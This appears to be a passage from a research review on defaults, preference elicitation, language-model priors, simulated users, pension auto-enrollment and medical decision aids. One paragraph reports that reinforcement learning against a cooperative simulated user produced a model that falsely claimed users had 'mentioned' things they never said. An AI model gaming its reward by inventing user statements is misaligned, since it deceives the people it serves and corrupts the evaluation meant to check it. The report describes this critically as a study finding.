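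Endorsement seems to matter more in other settings. Across the studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined, defaults were more effective when people could see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Dinner and colleagues also expect the causes of default effects to vary with the situation. They suggest that designers make switching easier when effort is the cause, and tell people that the default is not a recommendation when they infer an unintended one. Neither step would help much if the default has already shaped which reasons come to mind.

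### Defaults with reasons

Telling people that a default is meant to influence them typically does not weaken its effect. In five preregistered studies with 4,210 online participants, Desiraju and Berkeley Dietvorst tested a more informative message, which explains why the default suits most people and who should choose something else (Desiraju, 2023, *Essays on Information in Consumer Contexts*). For a choice of flights, such a message might say that most travelers prefer the direct flight because it saves two hours, but that those who would rather save $60 should take the connection.

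In the first study, 938 people put a $1 payment into one of two American retirement accounts for a simulated 20 years. Savers pay tax on the money at the start with a Roth account and at the end with a traditional account. The researchers told each person that their tax rate would probably rise, which favored the Roth, or probably fall, which favored the traditional account, so they knew in advance which account was better for each person. Participants kept the money that remained after interest and tax.

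Among participants who understood the instructions, 74 percent chose the better account when the default came with reasons, compared with 62 percent with an ordinary default and 63 percent with no default. The reasons helped most when the default was wrong for the person: the share who chose correctly rose from 48 to 68 percent (φ = 0.20, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). When the default was right, 80 percent accepted it with reasons and 75 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

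Two follow-up studies, with 766 and 783 people, added a group that saw the reasons without any default. Whenever there was a default, it was the Roth account. The table shows the share of people who chose the better account. The figures marked "about" follow from the averages Desiraju reports.

| What participants saw | Default wrong for them | Default right for them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither default nor reasons | about 40% | 87% |
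| Default only | 36% | 94% |
| Default with reasons | 56% | 92% |
| Reasons only | about 70% | about 90% |

Adding reasons to a default clearly helps people whom the default doesn't suit, and harms the others little or not at all. Giving reasons without a default helped that minority even more. The minority gained about 14 points compared with a default plus reasons, while the majority lost about 2. On those figures, removing the default would improve choices overall if it were wrong for more than about one person in eight. That threshold is rough, because the figures come from two separate studies and the 2-point loss may be due to chance.

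Another study used participants' existing differences. The 834 participants chose between two ten-question tests, labeled only A and B, and earned two cents for each correct answer. The default was an English test, and the alternative was about the television comedy *Parks and Recreation*. Those who saw a default with reasons averaged 5.17 correct answers, compared with 4.45 for an ordinary default and 4.35 for no default, a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. The share who chose the comedy test rose only from 15 percent with the ordinary default to 20 percent with the default with reasons, but their average score rose from 3.71 to 7.62 because those who chose it were better suited to it.

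This comparison favors the message because only the people who saw the reasons learned that one of the tests was about the show. Telling people this in any other way might have worked just as well. The retirement studies are fairer because everyone in them had the information needed to choose correctly.

In the last study, 889 people judged examples of the three formats in settings such as diet, privacy and organ donation. They rated defaults with reasons as easier to decide about and more open about the designer's thinking than either alternative, and as leaving people more autonomy than ordinary defaults but less than a free choice. These are opinions about imagined decisions, and Desiraju acknowledges that in real decisions it is often unclear which option is best for a person. Whoever writes the reasons also has to know how the majority differs from the minority, which is easy for taxes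 but harder for a patient choosing between treatments.

### Changing how the elicitor asks

Varying the starting value makes its influence on people measurable, though it does not remove it. Suppose the assistant randomly shows $25 to half of its travelers and $65 to the other half. If the average answers of the two groups differ by about $13, travelers are moving about a third of the way toward the figure they see. The assistant can then correct for this by subtracting a third of the starting value from each answer and multiplying the result by 1.5. A traveler who says $25 after seeing $45 gets a corrected value of $15.

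The correction also multiplies random errors by 1.5. It assumes that everyone's answer moves by the same fraction, so it would wrongly adjust the answer of someone who had a firm preference and ignored the figure. It is therefore safer for estimating a population prior than one traveler's preferences.

Asking a question before showing any default prevents the default from influencing that answer. Value-focused thinking, which the decision theorist Ralph Keeney developed, applies this approach to whole decisions. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) gives the example of someone who receives an attractive job offer. She should work out what she values in a job before comparing the offer with her present job, so that those two jobs do not determine what she considers. This argument fits the light-bulb results, in which the order of people's thoughts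 affected their choices, but those experiments did not test the method. A travel assistant could ask what matters on this trip before it displays any flights.

People with unsettled preferences may need more help than a well-timed question. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) compared ways for people to express preferences, including ratings, sorting and emotional reactions, for both whole vacations and features such as beaches. People generally liked methods that took little effort, but when a method let them express themselves more fully, the effort it took did not predict how much they liked it.

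In a second experiment, people's willingness to give detailed feedback depended on how familiar they were with an item and what they thought of it. They would rather add an emotional reaction than use a finer rating scale. In a third study, participants tried four prototypes and then helped to design an interface. They found it useful to explore how their interests, stated preferences and the available outcomes were connected, but did not want to do work that seemed unnecessary.

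These studies measured what people liked, which may not be what helps them choose well. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to accept a system that forced them to make explicit trade-offs, and note that the system's decisions were not necessarily worse.

### Whether any way of asking is neutral

If people construct their preferences while answering, every question format influences their answers. Removing the default does not prevent this, since the elicitor must still list the options in some order and ask about some attributes before others. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a default distorts people's answers, because there is no undistorted preference to compare those answers with.

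One reply is that some ways of constructing a preference are better than others. Carenini and Poole describe a "building code" for preferences, proposed by John Payne, James Bettman and a colleague, which lists common faults and remedies. For example, people tend to avoid trade-offs, so the elicitor should make them consider the full range of each attribute and show them what weights their answers imply. An answer given after someone has considered the trade-off is a better basis for a decision than one that depends on which option came first.

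The purpose of the elicitation also matters. Carenini and Poole distinguish predicting what people will do from helping them decide. An airline that wants to forecast sales should reproduce its real booking page, including the defaults, because customers will face the same influences. An adviser who wants to help a client decide should try to reduce those influences.

A hidden prior built from borrowed preferences can also affect people through the questions it removes. Carenini and Poole share Chen and Pu's concern that people who skip most of the questions may not understand or accept the advice, even if the borrowed model is exactly the one a full interview would have produced. They suggest measuring how much each question helps a person form preferences, or making up for missing questions with detailed explanations.

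The objection is also weaker than it seems. In Desiraju's retirement studies, the payoffs determined which account was better for each person, so a default that led people to the other account was clearly misleading. No payoff determines which light bulb a person should prefer, but many people's choices hardly depended on the starting point. Assuming nobody reacted against a default, the first light-bulb experiment implies that about 20 percent would have chosen incandescent bulbs and about 56 percent fluorescent ones, whichever type the contractor had installed. The remaining 24 percent would have kept whatever was installed.

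An elicitor cannot tell from a single answer whether someone belongs to that 24 percent. For an important decision, the elicitor can ask again later from the opposite starting point. If the person's choice changes, she needs help thinking the decision through, and neither answer is a sound basis for acting on her behalf.

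## Tests on recorded choices and simulated users

Experiments on people are slow, and each one can compare only a few ways of asking. To compare complete elicitation methods, researchers often use recorded choices or simulated users instead. With recorded choices, they hide some of what a person chose and check how well a method predicts it. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that has preferences and reveals them only when the elicitor asks. Many recent tests of both kinds concern the cold start, and several use a language model in place of missing data about other people.

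### A language model's guess as a prior

A population prior requires data on people who faced a similar choice, and a new product or service has no such data. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) use a language model instead. They give it a description of the choice and, optionally, of the user, for example a woman in her forties who commutes by train and pays her own fare. The model returns figures such as how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour.

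They ask about money because the weights in a utility function have no natural units. Nothing in everyday knowledge suggests whether the weight on travel time should be −0.4 or −4, but 30 francs an hour is plausible and 3,000 is not. A formula then turns the figure into a weight:

weight on a minute of travel = −c × (francs per hour ÷ 60)

where c is the utility of one franc. At 30 francs an hour, saving ten minutes counts as much as saving 5 francs. The researchers put a bell curve of fixed width around each weight, use the result as a prior, and revise it by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

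The method was tested on seven public datasets. The London data record real trips, while the other six come from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for 100 people per dataset, before it was given any of their choices. The survey-based prior is a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to between 284 and 1,204 other people.

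| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user | Survey-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
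| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When the language model had information about the user, its prior beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, somewhat overstate the benefit. On those datasets, the uninformed prior favored options with extreme prices or travel times, so it did worse than random guessing, which would score 35 and 25 percent. The survey-based prior beat the language model's on every dataset, although its lead on the beer data could be due to chance.

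The researchers also gave the language model a person's profile and past choices and had it predict the next choice directly. Direct prediction was never significantly better than building a prior and updating it, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

### The guess measured in surveyed people

Arcanjo and colleagues express the value of the guess as an exchange rate. They fitted survey-based priors to random groups of 2 to 400 people and looked for the group size at which the survey overtook the language model. The answer depends on how they scored the predictions. Accuracy counts only whether the option that a method considered most likely was the one the person chose. Log-loss also takes account of confidence:

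log-loss = −ln(probability given to the option the person chose)

Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With three options, a method that gives each a probability of one third has a log-loss of 1.10. A method that gives the chosen option 90 percent scores 0.11, while one that gives it only 5 percent scores 3.00.

Measured by log-loss, the language model's guess predicted choices about as well as a survey of 6 people on the Chinese car data, 7 on the American, 10 on Swiss travel, 12 on credit cards, 18 on London trips and electric cars, and 38 on beer. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. A handful of people are often enough to show which option is popular, but a model fitted to so few tends to be overconfident, which log-loss penalizes. On the Chinese car data,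 the guess had a slightly worse log-loss than the uninformed prior, but it still matched a survey of about 6 people because the smallest surveys did even worse than the prior.

The flight route shows why these numbers are small. If travelers' values of an hour have a standard deviation of σ and N travelers answer accurately, the survey average is typically off by σ/√N. A guess that is typically off by e is therefore as good as a survey of

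N = σ² ÷ e²

people. In the varied population, where σ is $20, a guess that is off by $5 is worth 16 people. To be worth 100, it would have to be within $2. In the similar population, where σ is $5, a guess that is off by $5 is worth a single person.

An airline with one booking page can easily afford forty interviews, but they are less practical for a general assistant that meets hundreds of kinds of decisions. A guessed prior seems most useful there. But for London trips, electric cars and beer, it was no more accurate than the uninformed prior after just one observed choice.

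Information about the user significantly improved accuracy on only three of the seven datasets, by 7 points on Swiss travel, 15 on London trips and 8 on beer. It lowered accuracy by 3 points on credit cards and made no clear difference on the other three. In log-loss, it raised the exchange rate noticeably only for Swiss travel, from 6 people to 10, and for beer, from 22 to 38. The survey-based prior also gained little from the same information outside London and beer, so the language model is not the only reason the gains were small.

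Some of the helpful profiles described circumstances and habits. The London profiles included whether someone could drive and had a car at home, and the beer profiles included the kind of beer the person usually bought. The credit-card profiles gave only age, sex and income, and they did not help, which fits the surveys in which such characteristics predicted preferences poorly. But the car-buyer profiles did not help either, even though they included daily mileage and whether the person could charge a car at home.

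The language model was much worse at judging its own uncertainty. The researchers had to widen the plausible ranges it gave for each figure about 16-fold before the prior learned from choices as fast as their fixed bell curve did. With the original ranges, six observed choices reduced log-loss on the Swiss data only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with 0.85 to 0.62 for the fixed curve. The spread of the model's replies when asked eight times was also too narrow, since it measures how consistently the model guesses rather than how much people differ. An elicitor can therefore take an average from a language model but should estimate the spread from another source.

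All seven datasets are public, so the language model may have learned published findings about some of them in training. Its guess could be less useful for a product that nobody has studied.

### Predicting one person's answers

Even if a short profile adds little, a long record might help. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested this on 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. Three language models predicted each person's answers to 183 questions. Each model was given either 38 basic facts about the person or those facts plus up to 728 of the person's other answers. The paper also tested one of the models, Qwen 3, with no information about the person.

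The accuracy score gives partial credit. On a seven-point scale, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 earns 0.83 out of 1. In one version of the test, Qwen 3 scored about 65 percent with no information about the person, 71 percent with the basic facts and 76 percent with all the available information. Most of the score therefore came from predictions that would fit almost anyone.

Correlation is more informative here because it measures whether the model ranks people correctly. It was zero with no information, 0.27 with the basic facts and 0.50 with the full record, and reached 0.59 in the best version. Squaring these figures suggests that the basic facts accounted for about 7 percent of the variation between people and the full record for 25 to 35 percent. Using the full record instead of only the basic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions, where people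 often departed from the usual answer, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third.

No elicitor could ask 700 questions, but a company with years of customer surveys may already have the answers. The number of questions mattered more than which ones were chosen. Records built from random questions worked about as well as records of the same length built from the questions on which people differed most.

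Results were less favorable in an earlier American test by Peng and colleagues, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe. Accuracy was 73.4 percent with no information, 74.6 percent with demographics and 74.8 percent with a full record. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 measures. The German study found too little variation with one model, slightly too much with another, and about the right amount with a third. An elicitor that estimated the variation among users from simulated people who are too alike would ask real users too few questions.

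### Starting points that do harm

A bad starting point can be worse than none, and researchers have studied this with bandit algorithms, which choose an option for each user in turn, observe the response and adjust. In these tests, regret is the number of times the algorithm picks an option that the person did not choose. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) proposed training a bandit on a language model's simulated choices before it is used with real people. This reduced early regret by 14 to 20 percent.

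In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately reversed some of the simulated choices to find out how inaccurate they could be before they did harm. They used three surveys of between 1,700 and 2,100 Americans, who chose between vaccines, immigrants to admit, or vacation destinations. The table shows how much the simulated choices reduced regret in the vaccine survey, compared with starting without them. Negative numbers mean that regret increased.

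| Simulated choices reversed | Reduction with 1,000 simulated choices | Reduction with 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

Reversing half the choices removes all their information, but they still do harm because the algorithm treats them as strong evidence that none of the vaccines' attributes matter. It then takes many real choices to outweigh that evidence. Ten thousand uninformative choices do more harm than one thousand because the algorithm treats them as stronger evidence.

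Results were never worse than starting from nothing, even when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the choices with random ones. With two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing 70 percent of the choices reverses only 35 percent of them. The table suggests this reversal rate is low enough for the choices to still help.

The researchers also derived a condition under which a starting point is sure to help, at least according to their upper limit on regret. With a single attribute, their measure of the error in the starting point is

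B = √A × |starting weight − true weight|

where A grows with the number of simulated choices. Ten times as many choices make the same mistake about three times as serious. The condition is that B must be smaller than the corresponding error from starting at zero. This is stricter than necessary, since a starting point can help without meeting it, but B is still informative. When the researchers estimated it for four language models, the model with less error always reduced regret more within the same survey.

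Without deliberate reversals, 10,000 simulated choices reduced regret by 7 to 12 percent for vaccines, depending on the language model, and made no clear difference for immigration. For vacations, simulated choices from GPT-4o reduced regret by 3.8 percent, but 3,000 from Qwen 3 increased it by about 2.4 percent compared with using none. Simulated choices from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo worked better in all three surveys than those from a version nine months newer.

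Bayley and colleagues suggest checking a starting point before using it, but estimating B requires real choices to compare with the simulated ones. If data from a few dozen people are enough to beat a language model's guess, as in the tests on recorded choices, the data collected for the check may make the guess unnecessary.

### When asking makes the reply worse

Simulated users let researchers test the questions themselves. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on ten sets of problems, including competition math, medicine and social situations, with 100 invented characters as the users. For each problem, a character cared about only a few of the 20 to 25 ways an explanation could vary, such as its use of jargon, analogies or reassurance. The character answered questions briefly and volunteered nothing.

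Each model wrote a generic reply, a reply after asking up to five questions, and a reply with full knowledge of the character's preferences. Another language model judged how well each reply suited the character. The researchers then put the result on a scale:

score = 100 × (reply after questions − generic reply) ÷ (reply with full knowledge − generic reply)

Suppose the generic reply gets 3.0 points out of 5 and the fully informed one gets 4.5. A reply written after asking questions then scores 20 if it gets 3.3 points and −20 if it gets 2.7.

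Scores were negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29 percent. Each score averages about 1,000 conversations, so this does not mean that 29 percent of conversations went badly. Six of the 61 were within a point of zero. The scores ranged from −50, for OpenAI's o3 on logic problems, to 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition math. No model achieved half of the possible improvement on any problem set.

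One cause was that the models asked too few questions, about one and a half on average out of the five allowed. Models that asked more tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.45. Li and colleagues also blame over-correction, in which a model changes parts of the reply that were already fine. For example, a user who asks for plain language might get a much shorter reply, even though she also wanted detail.

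When the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, asking more improved replies to social problems but worsened replies to math and science problems. Models were also less accurate when they tried to suit the user. They answered 65.2 percent of problems correctly in their generic replies, 61.8 percent when given the user's preferences at the start, and 60.1 percent when they had to ask for them. The drop was largest in competition math, at 12 points. The researchers suspect that training on math problems has made models rely on a few familiar ways of solving them, but they did not test this.

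The newest models in the study, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Benchmarks from 2026 show that newer models still have difficulty asking good questions, but they use different tasks, so they do not show whether the 29 percent has fallen. In a shopping example from *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions before it looked at the available dresses. The simulated user could answer only some of these questions, and some were repeats. The model found the right dress on the last permitted turn, after its descriptions of actual dresses had helped the user work out what she wanted.

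Models have a similar problem with taking initiative in general. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether 16 models would offer useful help that nobody had requested. In "recovery" situations, one of the three kinds it tested, no model succeeded more than 37 percent of the time, and success had little relation to scores on standard reasoning and coding tests. *ProactBench* attributes this to the models' habits rather than a lack of ability.

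Other benchmarks now test when an assistant should ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an assistant could infer from the user's history from those that only the user can supply, so it can penalize unnecessary questions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether an assistant uses an ordinary task to ask about a preference that will be useful to know in a later session. On the flight route, such an assistant would ask how much an hour is worth to the user, even when the choice for the current booking is obvious.

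### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called CAPE on four of the same problem sets. CAPE learns which preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of other users. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user to rate five of 15 features of an explanation and predicts the ratings of the other ten.

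CAPE uses linear regression to make its prediction for each feature. It estimates a weight for every other feature, multiplies the user's answers by these weights, and adds up the results. The model has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

In the table, as before, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written with full knowledge of the user scores 100. The prompted model was instructed to ask good questions. The trained model was the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its questions led to a reply that suited the user well.

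| Method | Medicine | Math | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, five questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Trained model, five questions | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The population average achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement without asking any questions, and CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points. The prompted model, Llama 3.1 8B, did far worse than the population average even after asking five questions. It is a small model from 2024, so a current one would probably do better. Still, a few answers are of limited use without information about what people usually want.

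The trained model did poorly because it received one reward for a whole conversation, with no signal for which questions had helped. There are 360,360 ways to choose and order five of 15 questions, far too many to try on every kind of user. On the math problems, the model ended up asking everyone the same questions. On social situations and common sense, its results after 15 questions were worse than CAPE's after one.

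Bose and colleagues also measured adaptivity, which is how often two users who had given the same answers so far got different next questions after one rated a feature 5 and the other rated it 1. It was 39 to 62 percent for CAPE, depending on the problem set, and 0 to 28 percent for the trained model. The version of CAPE used on math and social situations picked its questions partly at random, so some of the differences there may be due to chance. Another model, trained for general conversation, changed its next question 28 to 44 percent of the time but scored only 20 to 26 on suiting the user, so adaptivity doesn't guarantee quality.

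When the researchers removed the learned correlations, CAPE stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. Without the correlations, an answer about one feature gives no information about the others, and most questions are about features the user doesn't care about. A typical user cared about only two to four of the 15 features. If a user cares about three, asking about five features chosen at random will cover one of the three on average, with about a 2 percent chance of covering all three.

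Choosing questions adaptively mattered much less. With the correlations included, five adaptive questions closed 24 percent of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, compared with 21 percent for five random questions. Adaptive elicitation saved about one question per user. On the judge's five-point scale, the best adaptive method beat random questions by 0.01, which is no more than the usual variation between trials. The choice of questions may matter more for a single decision like the flight booking, where a question about the wrong price can be worthless.

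*Structure, Not Belief* (2026) found a similar advantage for correlations in bandit algorithms. It used a language model to identify which options belong together, rather than to estimate how popular each would be, so that a response to one option would also inform the estimates for the others. In a test with 200 news articles, this reduced regret by 40 to 42 percent for three user profiles. A starting estimate of each article's popularity soon lost its influence as real data came in.

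### What simulated users leave out

Recorded choices come from real people, with their mistakes and changes of mind. But most of the choices in these tests were hypothetical, and a record contains no answers to questions the original survey left out. It also cannot show how a question or default would have changed what the person chose. Simulated users can respond to new questions, but their answers are often more consistent than real people's. The shopper looking for a dress worked out some of her preferences during the conversation, while the simulated users in the tests of CAPE had fixed preferences from the start and were instructed to answer consistently. The instructions did not make them tire or drift toward a figure the elicitor mentioned.

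Real people are less consistent. In one American study that Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, language models predicted people's answers with an accuracy of 0.72, or 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People therefore gave the same answers again only about 82 percent of the time. On the flight route, errors as large as the differences between travelers more than halved the value of a question. Similar errors could shrink CAPE's gain of 4 to 6 points. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences.

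The simulated users in these tests also had instructions to say "I don't have a strong preference" when a question did not concern them. A real person may instead answer on the spot, as people did in Slovic's experiments, and the elicitor would then record a preference that the person does not have.

Language models also generated the characters' preferences. To check them, Li and colleagues had three people judge which features of an explanation were relevant in 20 scenarios. The models' selections agreed with the majority 61.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The correlations CAPE learned may therefore reflect which preferences language models tend to group together. If the characters are also more alike than real people, the population average will perform better in this test than it would with real users.

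Some methods can exploit a simulated user's cooperativeness. When Bose and colleagues used a more cooperative simulated user, reinforcement learning produced a model that began its questions with "You mentioned" and then referred to things the user had never said. A real customer would probably complain, but the simulated user went along with these questions, so nothing in the training discouraged them.

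Results can also depend on which language model plays the user. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), GPT-5-mini accepted 71 percent of GPT-5's proposals when playing the user, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 35 percent. The ranking of assistants changed too. With GPT-5-mini as the user, GPT-5 completed 37 percent of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 35 percent, but with another model as the user, GPT-5 completed 36.5 percent and Gemini 3 Flash completed 44.5 percent.

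Selecting questions carefully brought little benefit in tests on both real Germans' answers and simulated users' ratings, which supports the finding that knowledge of the population matters more than clever questions. It is much less certain how much asking questions helps. Researchers could measure this by asking real people CAPE's five questions, then having them compare the resulting reply with one written for the average user, without telling them which is which.

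## Shared defaults in pensions, medicine and AI assistants

Pension plans offer the best evidence on how long real people keep a default and how well it serves them over the years, because employers' records cover thousands of workers from the day they start. Simulated users cannot show either. The evidence from medicine and AI assistants is more limited, but it includes cases in which doctors or companies misjudged what people wanted.

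### A company that made new employees choose

Carroll and colleagues tested active decisions with a natural experiment, in which an ordinary change at a company created two comparable groups. Until November 1997, a large American financial company required new full-time employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. The form came in a packet with legally required forms, and the human resources department reminded anyone who forgot it. Only 5 percent failed to return it. The company left those people out of the plan by default but did not publicize this.

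The company then moved the plan from paper to a telephone system. New employees received a number to call if they wanted to enroll, and anyone who did nothing stayed out. Managers made the change for convenience and did not expect it to affect enrollment.

Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 people who joined the company in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 who joined in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69 percent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 41 percent of the second, which took 30 months to reach 69 percent. Nine months after joining, the first group was saving an average of 4.8 percent of pay, counting nonparticipants as zero, while the second was saving 3.6 percent and needed more than 33 months to catch up.

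The gap in enrollment shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half, so many people who didn't enroll at first under the telephone system seem to have been putting off the decision rather than rejecting the plan. The form raised account balances relative to pay only in the lower half of the distribution. At the 75th and 90th percentiles, balances were almost the same in both groups.

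The deadline does not seem to have made people choose more carelessly, because age, pay, sex and marital status explained slightly more of the variation in savings rates in the group with the form. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in a hurry may instead have ignored personal circumstances that the data do not cover.

The comparison assumes that the groups wanted to save similar amounts on average and that nothing else that changed between 1997 and 1998 had much effect on saving. The groups were similar in age, pay and region. The largest difference was that 56 percent of the first group were married, compared with 50 percent of the second. Adjusting for such differences did not change the conclusions. Both samples include only people who stayed at the company for roughly a year and a half or more, so the results may not apply to those who left sooner.

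In 1997 the company also added loans and more investment funds to the plan. These changes should have made the plan more attractive to the second group, so the true effect of the form may be larger than 28 points. The old rules also made people who did not enroll in their first month wait until January, which could have led some to enroll sooner. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap should then have closed within a year. The researchers could not separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of using paper instead of a telephone.

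Simply reminding people seems to do much less. At another company, 1,503 employees who had not enrolled received a survey about their retirement savings. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3 percent enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not answer. The 3.3 percent is only about four people, but the result doesn't suggest that thinking about the plan was enough to make people join. Simplifying the decision worked better. Participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when companies let employees enroll by signing a card with a preselected savings rate and investment, or through a simplified web page.

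### How long workers keep a pension default

Many employers now enroll workers in pension plans automatically and let them opt out. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three companies where participation under automatic enrollment exceeded 85 percent however long people had worked there. When the same companies required workers to sign up, participation was between 26 and 43 percent after six months and between 57 and 69 percent after three years.

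These figures fit the natural experiment fairly well. If workers at the four companies had similar preferences, roughly 70 percent would join when asked directly. Automatic enrollment would then include some people who would have refused, and a sign-up rule would at first leave out many who would have accepted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that most of the rise in participation under automatic enrollment does not come from "tricking" people into joining.

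The default savings rate suits people less well than automatic enrollment itself. Before 2006, about three quarters of American companies with automatic enrollment set the rate at 2 or 3 percent of pay, while workers who chose for themselves saved 7 percent on average. Yet the median worker took more than two years to leave a 2 or 3 percent default. A worker who earns $50,000 a year and wants to save 7 percent but stays at 3 percent for two years contributes $4,000 less than she intended.

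Some workers also take the default as advice, but apparently only about investments. When one company introduced automatic enrollment, employees not covered by it moved their money toward the new default fund but did not move their savings rates toward the new default rate. This is partly why Carroll and colleagues recommend a default for investments but not for savings rates.

### The long-run effect on savings

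High participation does not necessarily mean much more saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same retirement balance, net of withdrawals and any employer contributions lost by leaving early.

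| Policy introduced | Companies | Increase in savings rate, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrollment | 4 | 0.6 points |
| Automatic increases, where enrollment was already automatic | 2 | 0.2 points |
| Both together | 3 | 0.8 points |

The average across the nine companies was 0.6 percentage points. Extrapolating from first-year results, as early research did, would have given 2.6 points. For a worker who earns $50,000, these figures equal $300 and $1,300 a year.

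Much of the shortfall comes from workers without automatic enrollment gradually raising their savings rates. The economist Taha Choukhmane found the same in 46 plans, where automatic enrollment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year among workers who stayed with their employer. He also found that people whose employer had enrolled them automatically were less likely to save at their next job if they had to sign up themselves.

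Many people also reject automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 companies, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Earlier research had suggested an acceptance rate of 85 percent, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Such frequent opting out is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep any default their employer sets.

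High staff turnover reduces the effect further. Some workers leave before they are fully entitled to their employer's contributions, and departing workers withdraw 42 percent of the money in their accounts. Some of them may never have wanted to save that much. Others may have wanted to save but found the cash hard to resist, because of the same present bias that made the default useful. It is impossible to tell these explanations apart from the balances alone.

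Nine companies are a small sample, and acceptance of automatic increases was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, among plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raises the estimated effect to 0.9 points for automatic increases alone and 1.1 points for the combined policy, still well below the early projections. An earlier paper, *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018), found a similarly small effect for automatic enrollment, which raised retirement balances by 4 to 5 percent of first-year pay after eight years, or a little over half a percent of pay per year.

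The new estimates weaken the case for automatic enrollment as a way to increase retirement wealth, but the choice of default may still matter to individuals. An average effect near zero can include people who would have saved just as much anyway, people who saved more because of the default, and people who stayed at 3 percent when they would otherwise have chosen more.

### What doctors think patients want

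Doctors who recommend a treatment without asking about a patient's priorities rely on their own assumptions about what patients want, and those assumptions can be wrong. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn, 2012) cites a survey about breast cancer in which keeping the breast was a top priority for 7 percent of patients, while doctors put the figure at 71 percent. Living as long as possible was a top priority for 59 percent of patients considering chemotherapy, compared with 96 percent according to doctors.

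In a 2001 study, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues found that doctors and patients differed in how strongly they wanted to prevent strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The drug warfarin prevents some of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers asked about 60 doctors and 60 patients at high risk of the condition how many additional bleeds they would accept in return for the protection. Patients would accept about 17 per 100 people over two years, and doctors about 10. A doctor who followed her own judgment could therefore withhold the drug from patients who would want it.

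Both studies mainly show that doctors misjudge the average patient, an error they could correct with a good survey. A doctor who learned that only 7 percent of women put keeping the breast first would have a much better starting point. She would still not know whether a particular patient was in that 7 percent, and for a patient who was, the corrected assumption would be worse than the old one.

### Decision aids

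A decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out a medical decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing, across 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatments and joint replacement.

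| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
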